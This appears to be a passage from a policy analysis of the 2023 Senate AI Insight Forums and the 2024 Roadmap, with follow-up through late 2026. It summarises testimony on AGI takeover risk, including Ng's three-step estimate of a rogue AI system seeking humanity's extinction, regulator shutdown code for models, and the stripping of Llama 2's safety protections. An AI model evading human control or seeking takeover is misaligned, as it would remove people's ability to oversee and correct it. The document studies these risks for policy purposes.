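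The comparison is flawed because physicists could explain why the collider was safe, whereas by Russell's account nobody at the forum claimed to know how to control AGI. The physicists' explanation was that cosmic rays have been causing more violent collisions for billions of years.

Still, Omaar proposed preparing for the risk with an institute modeled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. It would define AGI, develop tests for it and plan whom to alert if it appeared. The institute would be useful if AGI arrives gradually, but much less so if the first system to pass the tests is already beyond control.

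Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who runs the investment firm AI Fund, gave the most detailed argument that the risk is tiny. Ng (2023), in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, broke an AI takeover within 100 years into three steps and estimated the chance of each:

- A leading AI system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity: less than 1 in 1,000.
- Other leading AI systems fail to notice and stop it: less than 1 in 100.
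- The rogue system gains the means to kill everyone: less than 1 in 100.

Multiplying these gives 1 in 10 million. Ng called the calculation hypothetical and asked Congress to fund agencies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to do it properly.

The method is useful because it shows where people disagree, but the result depends heavily on the inputs. If each step had a 1 in 10 chance, the total would be 1 in 1,000, which is ten thousand times higher than Ng's estimate. Bourgon would put the chance of the first step far above 1 in 10. Ng's second step also assumes that other AI systems would be trustworthy, although a flaw in a common training method could affect them all. His scenario also leaves out Bengio's slow handover, which could happen without a single rogue system.

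Ng also opposed regulating AI models by size. He argued that a large electric motor can do more damage than a small one, but governments regulate cars and weapons, not motors. He wanted rules for applications such as medical devices, and more transparency from platforms that reach many people. The analogy fits most software, but not a model that can choose its own applications, as Bengio and Russell feared autonomous AI might.

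Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023) that "AI doomerism" was itself the danger. He said it would lead to licensing rules that large companies could exploit to shut out startups, and that slowing down would give China an advantage. He defended open-source AI on the grounds that thousands of outsiders can find and fix flaws in public code.

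In response to the worry that nobody understands how AI models reach their conclusions, Casado wrote, incorrectly, that recent advances had "now solved this problem". Kaplan, whose company was researching it, told the same forum that it was "a very difficult problem" but that he was optimistic about it. The error matters because Casado's case for open models relies on people being able to inspect them, and reading a model's weights is nothing like reading ordinary source code.

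### People already being harmed

Janet Haven, executive director of the research institute Data & Society, thought Congress should not choose its priorities by comparing doomsday scenarios. In *Written Statement of Janet Haven* (2023), she pointed to racially biased medical treatment, arbitrary decisions about benefits and civil rights abuses in policing. She called doomsday "a risk" but saw no evidence that justified making it the main focus. She also questioned alignment as a goal, since a system can do what its developer intends and still serve an unjust purpose.

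Haven's remedies would have helped with both kinds of harm. She wanted mandatory testing before deployment, and the power for organizations to refuse or stop using an AI system that proved unsafe. She said the second power was essential for people worried about existential risk too. Cummings (2023), in *A Trauma-Informed Approach to Auditing Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems*, also focused on present harms, but proposed that auditors look for the psychological trauma that biased systems inflict on people and communities.

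### What Schumer said everyone agreed on

*Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (Schumer, 2023) listed four points on which he thought "we can all agree". AI had enormous potential but posed immediate and long-term risks. Competition among open-source developers could help make AI safer, but only if the leading companies took a more modular and open approach. The country needed enforceable guardrails to prevent a race to the bottom. Alignment research was key to reducing existential risk, so the federal government should help make sure it happened quickly and in the United States.

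Few of the specific proposals in the written statements made it into this list.

| Proposal | Who made it | In Schumer's closing statement |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing or proof of safety for the most powerful systems | Bourgon, Bengio, Russell | No |
| Government power to stop a dangerous system | Bourgon, Bengio, Russell | No |
| International coordination on AI safety | Bourgon, Bengio, Russell | No |
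| Registration of advanced chips or models | Bourgon, Bengio | No |
| Government control over open release | Bengio, Russell | No |
| Protection for open-source AI | Ng, Casado | Partly: open-source competition as a safety aid |
| Mandatory testing | Bourgon, Haven | Only as unspecified "guardrails" |
| More alignment research | Bengio, Russell | Yes |
| Public funding to assess risks | Bourgon, Ng | No |
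| An institute to detect AGI | Omaar | No |

Schumer announced agreement on a point about open source that two of the best-known scientists in the room had opposed in writing. Russell had written that open-source language models "dramatically increased" every new risk on his list, and he wanted each copy to register itself and contain code that let a regulator shut it down. Bengio pointed out that people had stripped the safety protections from Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. He thought a regulator, not a chief executive, should decide whether to release a powerful model openly. Schumer's statement was much closer to the views of Ng and Casado. He may have had his closing remarks drafted before the discussion, as often happens, which would explain why he announced an agreement that didn't exist.

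Schumer opened the morning by asking whether other countries would adopt guardrails if the United States did, but by the end the discussion no longer included international cooperation.

### The same two scientists in public

Bengio and Russell had already made their case in public on 25 July 2023, at the oversight hearing titled "Principles for Regulation". The only other witness was Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

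Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio gave nearly the same central message in public testimony and at the closed forum, so neither seems to have needed privacy to say what he thought. Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, asked how people could keep power forever over entities more powerful than themselves, and he repeated the sentence word for word at the forum in December. Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, began by saying that he and other leading researchers had sharply shortened their estimates of when AI would reach human level, and he made the same point at the forum.

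Russell's public testimony in July was also fuller than his December forum statement. The statement left out a list of regulatory proposals, solutions to present harms, research directions and parts of a plan to prevent hardware from running unsafe AI, and referred senators to the testimony for them.

Each witness also had far more time in July. If the hearing ran to the average length of the oversight hearings, each had about 50 minutes, including senators' questions, compared with about seven at the risk forum. Some of the extra time went to the existential threat, which took up a surprising amount of the July hearing.

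The forum was better than the hearing at bringing out disagreement. All three witnesses at the July hearing took catastrophic risk seriously, and Amodei had signed a statement that May calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority. Nobody with views like Ng's or Casado's was there to challenge them. At the December forum, Russell could have asked Ng to defend his figure of 1 in 1,000, and Ng could have asked Russell how any developer would prove that a language model will never defame anyone.

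Nobody outside the room can find out whether they did. For the July hearing, *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) provides the questions and answers, and the proceedings fill the first 38 pages of the official volume (US Senate, 2023). For the forum, the public has Schumer's opening question and his list of topics, but almost nothing of what the other three hosts asked. Schumer's office posted no statement from Huey-Meei Chang, a Georgetown specialist in Chinese science and technology, who was probably best placed to say whether China would also slow down if the United States did.

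## What came of the forums, and what it means for researchers who advise Congress

### What the Roadmap asked for

The hosts, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, published the Roadmap on 15 May 2024, five months after the risk forum. Its biggest request was for Congress to spend at least $32 billion a year on non-defense AI innovation as soon as possible, with emergency funding to fill the gap until then. Funding for defense projects would be on top of that. The $32 billion figure came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Eric Schmidt, a guest at two of the forums, had chaired. According to the hosts' summary of the second forum, every attendee supported spending at that level. The summary does not mention licensing, although Max Tegmark had proposed it to that forum in writing.

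The section on AI risk takes up less than two of the Roadmap's 31 pages. In it, the hosts encourage companies to test their systems in detail and not to release any that "cannot meet industry standards", but they do not say who would write those standards or what would happen to a company that ignored them. They ask Senate committees to consider rules based on what AI systems can do, provided that the rules protect companies' confidential information and leave room for innovation. They also want a framework for deciding when the law should require testing before release, but they set no threshold themselves.

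Artificial general intelligence (AGI) appears in the national security section, in a list that also includes space debris. The hosts noted that people disagree about what AGI is, and asked committees to define it with experts' help, estimate how likely and how dangerous it is, and then develop a policy.

Most of the recommendations are for a committee to "consider", "explore" or "develop" something, and they have no deadlines. This fit Schumer's original plan, in which committees would write the laws. According to Lawfare, when critics complained about the lack of specifics, he replied that the Roadmap was meant to inform committees, and that he hoped they would produce bipartisan bills the Senate could pass by the end of the year.

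### What survived from the risk forum

Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Malo Bourgon had asked for licensing or proof of safety before anyone deployed the most powerful systems. The Roadmap went less far, leaving committees to consider when testing before release should be compulsory. It would not require developers to prove that their systems are safe, and it contains no license, off-switch or registry of advanced chips. It does recommend that committees examine whether security mechanisms built into chips are feasible.

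The dispute about thresholds ended in a compromise. Bengio had wanted to use computing power as a rough guide, while Andrew Ng had opposed regulating models by size. The hosts mentioned computing power and type of use as possible criteria but chose capabilities instead. They also said committees should explore "proxy metrics" where tests cannot measure capabilities directly. Computing power is the obvious proxy, so Bengio's idea remained in a weaker form, but the hosts gave no number, so a committee would have to reopen the dispute.

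The Roadmap kept more of the requests for analysis than of the other proposals. Hodan Omaar wanted an institute to define AGI and develop tests for it, and Ng wanted public agencies to estimate the risk properly. The Roadmap gives both jobs to committees, which have few people qualified to do them. Schumer mentioned neither idea in his closing statement at the forum, so the hosts or their staff may have gone back to the written statements.

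Schumer had called alignment research key to reducing existential risk, but the word "alignment" does not appear in the Roadmap. The hosts also renamed the forum "Safeguarding Against AI Risks". They did ask for research on the risks of AI capabilities and for funding for the US AI Safety Institute, a government body set up to evaluate advanced models.

These similarities don't prove that the forum influenced the Roadmap. Bengio and Russell had made much the same proposals in public at the July 2023 oversight hearing, and Senate staff could have taken them from there.

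The Roadmap also contains the only official account of what people said at the risk forum, a single paragraph with no names. It reports that participants "varied substantially" in how much they worried about catastrophe and mostly agreed on the need for more research and collaboration. It does not mention that three of the scientists and advocates wanted the government to be able to stop a dangerous system.

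### How people reacted

Business groups were pleased. Richards (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, counted more than 80 recommendations and said many matched what the Chamber had long wanted, including a public research resource for AI. Rounds defended the spending, telling reporters that it could help cure some cancers and would "pay dividends" for taxpayers (Fortune, 2024).

Civil society groups were mostly disappointed or angry, according to a round-up by Tech Policy Press. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West run the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies. In a statement, they called the proposals "no substitute for enforceable law" and argued that companies should have to show that their products are safe before release. They also worried that the $32 billion would strengthen the largest firms. The consumer group Public Citizen was milder. In *Senate AI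 Roadmap Identifies Critical Threats*, its president, Robert Weissman, said the hosts had identified the issues well but had endorsed few solutions.

Five days after the Roadmap came out, 53 organizations and advocates released a rebuttal, according to EPIC (2024), the privacy group that helped lead it. The rebuttal became known as the shadow report, and one contributor's copy is titled *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (Friends of the Earth, 2024). It collected research and proposals on subjects the hosts had largely passed over. Axios (2024) quoted its contributors' warning that a legislative process with industry "in the driver's seat" would fail the public.

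Some of this criticism came from groups that had taken part in the forums. Color Of Change, whose president, Rashad Robinson, had attended the sixth forum, contributed to the shadow report. Chris Lewis of Public Knowledge had attended the same forum. His organization called the Roadmap "an important step forward" that left key questions open, and supported many of the shadow report's goals.

People worried about catastrophic risk had a different complaint. The AI safety blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through the report line by line in *The Schumer Report on AI (RTFB)* and observed that existential risk had always received relatively little time. The report spends few pages on the subject and only one of the nine forums was devoted to it, which supports his point.

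### Why so little became law

Congress did not pass a broad AI law before Schumer lost his majority in January 2025. Hickok and Rotenberg recount that bills on deceptive AI in elections, disclosure in political advertising, safeguards for high-risk systems, and personal data all failed despite support from both parties. The Roadmap had also supported considering a narrower law against sharing intimate images without consent, and in 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which covers AI-generated images too.

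Schumer blamed Senate Republicans, saying they had walked away from negotiations on bipartisan AI bills. This is plausible because most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, and Democrats held 51 seats. A bill would also have needed to pass the House, which Republicans controlled. But to show that the walkout was decisive, Schumer would need evidence that the two sides had been close to a text that could pass, and that Republicans left for reasons other than its content. Todd Young, a Republican co-host of the forums, was already doubtful before the Roadmap came out. Asked whether Congress would pass a big AI bill, he answered, "Not in the really near term," according to The Washington Times (2024).

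Hickok and Rotenberg think that closing the forums to the public contributed to the outcome. They argue that without public hearings, neither the press nor the public understood the proposals or why Congress needed to act. This explains the outcome only if the forums kept people ignorant and better-informed voters would have changed some senators' minds.

The first part is doubtful because Senate committees held public hearings on AI before and during the forums, and the texts of the bills were public too. Hickok and Rotenberg would have a stronger case if they argued that the forums drew attention away from those hearings, since the first forum got far more coverage than a typical subcommittee meeting.

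Their own polling figures are mixed evidence that public concern moves Congress. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in June 2026, yet the Senate was still stuck that September. However, 56 percent of voters in the November midterms called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, and within weeks senators were competing over who had the best plan to regulate AI. Public pressure seems to have changed the agenda, but voters may have been reacting to electricity bills and data centers near their homes, concerns that a televised forum in 2023 would hardly have affected.

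The public hearings are the closest comparison to the forums. Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senior Democrat and Republican on the subcommittee that held the oversight hearings, worked in public and wrote legislation together. Openness was not enough either, since *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that they were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill in September 2026, three years after those hearings began.

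This does not rule out the forums as a cause, because the two efforts were never independent. The same senators took part in both, and the same leaders controlled the floor. There is also no proper control case, which would be a similar Congress facing the same technology and the same opposition without the closed meetings. Records of the negotiations, or interviews with the staff who took part, could at least show whether Republicans left over policy, election-year politics or distrust of the process.

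Timing may have mattered as much as either explanation. Schumer had promised to do years of work in months, but the Roadmap came out eleven months after his June 2023 speech, less than six months before a presidential election. If he had taken a draft bill straight to committees, it might still have failed, but it would have had more time.

### The question returns in 2026

Republicans controlled the Senate in 2025 and 2026. The most promising negotiations on AI safety in 2026 involved Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. In September, senators were debating whether the commerce secretary should be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). This "duty of care" is much closer than anything in the Roadmap to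 what Bengio and Russell asked for, though it is weaker than a license.

The negotiators disagreed about how far to go, and by the end of the month the talks had stalled. Cruz said there was still no bipartisan agreement on a bill, so the committee could not vote on one before the election, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) linked the lack of consensus to President Trump's opposition to regulation.

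Schumer meanwhile asked for another closed meeting. On 14 September 2026, FingerLakes1.com's *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026) reported that he wanted administration officials to brief all senators on how they tested advanced models, kept chips from China and prepared for AI-enabled cyberattacks. He had not announced a date. Secrecy is easier to justify here than it was for a forum on copyright, because officials may need to describe weaknesses in power grids or hospitals. But he also complained that the administration had not published its testing framework, and a classified briefing would not let anyone outside the Senate see it.

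Democrats won both chambers in November, and the contest to lead them in the Senate became partly a debate about how the Senate should handle AI. On 19 November, John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to Schumer and his challenger, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, proposing a select committee on AI, a panel set up for that particular subject. Hickenlooper (2026) wanted it to have enough power and resources to keep up with the technology and to shine a "constant spotlight on AI". He also suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable versions of themselves.

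Van Hollen told reporters the same day that the Senate "moves like a glacier" compared with the risks of AI (Popli, 2026, *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer*). In a letter replying to Hickenlooper (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*), he proposed a joint House-Senate committee to hear a range of experts and develop bipartisan bills. He also wanted mandatory independent evaluations of leading AI companies and a revival of the Office of Technology Assessment, the expert agency that advised Congress until it lost its funding in 1995.

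Either committee would address the problem the hosts had raised in 2024, that AI does not fit within any one committee's jurisdiction. Unlike the forums, a select committee would also fall under the Senate's open-meeting rule. But the Select Committee on Intelligence does most of its work in private, and a committee on AI could close many of its meetings on national security grounds.

Schumer defeated Van Hollen by 38 votes to 12 in a secret ballot on 1 December, according to ABC News' *Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader* (2026). He does not appear to have endorsed either committee or announced another round of forums. His spokesperson told Newsweek that he had spent months working with incoming committee chairs on an AI agenda for January, which suggests that he plans to rely on the ordinary committees. Democrats will gain subpoena power on 3 January 2027, and *Anticipating the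 Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks the AI investigations they have promised. More of the evidence Congress hears next may therefore come from witnesses compelled to appear.

### What the formats meant for a researcher

The last of the oversight hearings, "Insiders' Perspectives", shows what a public hearing can do that a forum can't. On 17 September 2024, four witnesses with experience inside AI companies testified. William Saunders, formerly of OpenAI, said that for long periods he and hundreds of other employees could have bypassed the company's access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said that leading companies treated AGI as a serious goal and some insiders thought it could be only a few years away.

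Anyone can check what Saunders said and quote it to a regulator or a journalist. At the first forum, Tristan Harris also made a serious accusation against Meta about Llama 2, but outsiders know it mostly from secondhand accounts. This difference affects scholarship too, since Leach could analyze the oversight hearings because recordings and transcripts exist, but nobody can do the same for the forums.

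One advantage of the forum was that Mark Zuckerberg was there to answer Harris. Nobody from OpenAI testified alongside Saunders, so senators could not hear the company's reply immediately.

Margaret Mitchell, who used to work at Google, took part in both a forum and a hearing. At the fourth forum, she shared about two hours with 15 other people. At the insiders' hearing, she was one of four witnesses. If that hearing was as long as the average of the six hearings, it allowed about 37 minutes per witness.

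A researcher with only a few minutes has to decide beforehand which point matters most. Bourgon's comparison with Russian roulette suited a thirty-second answer because a senator could remember it without knowing anything about AI. Dominique Harrison and Tegmark each had a point they were unable to develop during a forum. Researchers in that position may be able to make a whole argument only in their written statements.

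But a written statement helps only if people can find it. Schumer's office left out Huey-Meei Chang's statement when it posted the papers from the risk forum, and a link to it appeared only five months later, in the Roadmap's appendix. The appendix links to statements from 16 of the 17 participants in the risk forum but to none from the first forum, which most senators attended. Bourgon avoided this problem by publishing his statement himself on the day he spoke. It also makes sense for researchers to write down what they said aloud, because the official summary may reduce it to a phrase such as "quite concerned".

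Nobody can apply for a place at either kind of meeting, but people who get one invitation often get another, as Bengio and Russell did. Their fame probably explains both invitations, so a less famous researcher can't count on one hearing leading to another. Researchers can also publish without an invitation, as the shadow report's contributors did. The report reached the press within days, though there is little sign that it changed any bill.

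Researchers also have to decide how much to ask for. The Roadmap included the risk forum's requests for definitions and estimates, but not its requests for licenses and off-switches. Researchers still have reason to ask for more than studies, because someone who fears extinction, as Bourgon did, would mislead senators by asking only for a definition of AGI. But they can include a smaller first step alongside larger demands. Bourgon, for example, asked the executive branch only to explore his plan for monitored hardware sites.

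The follow-up matters most because the forums produced no bill of their own. Few senators came to the risk forum, but many staff did, and the Roadmap then left nearly every decision to committees. Russell's forum statement referred those staff to his longer July testimony. Staff may matter even more in 2027. Schumer's office says the incoming chairs have been working on their agenda for months, so a researcher who waits for an invitation in January may find that the committees have already drafted their bills.
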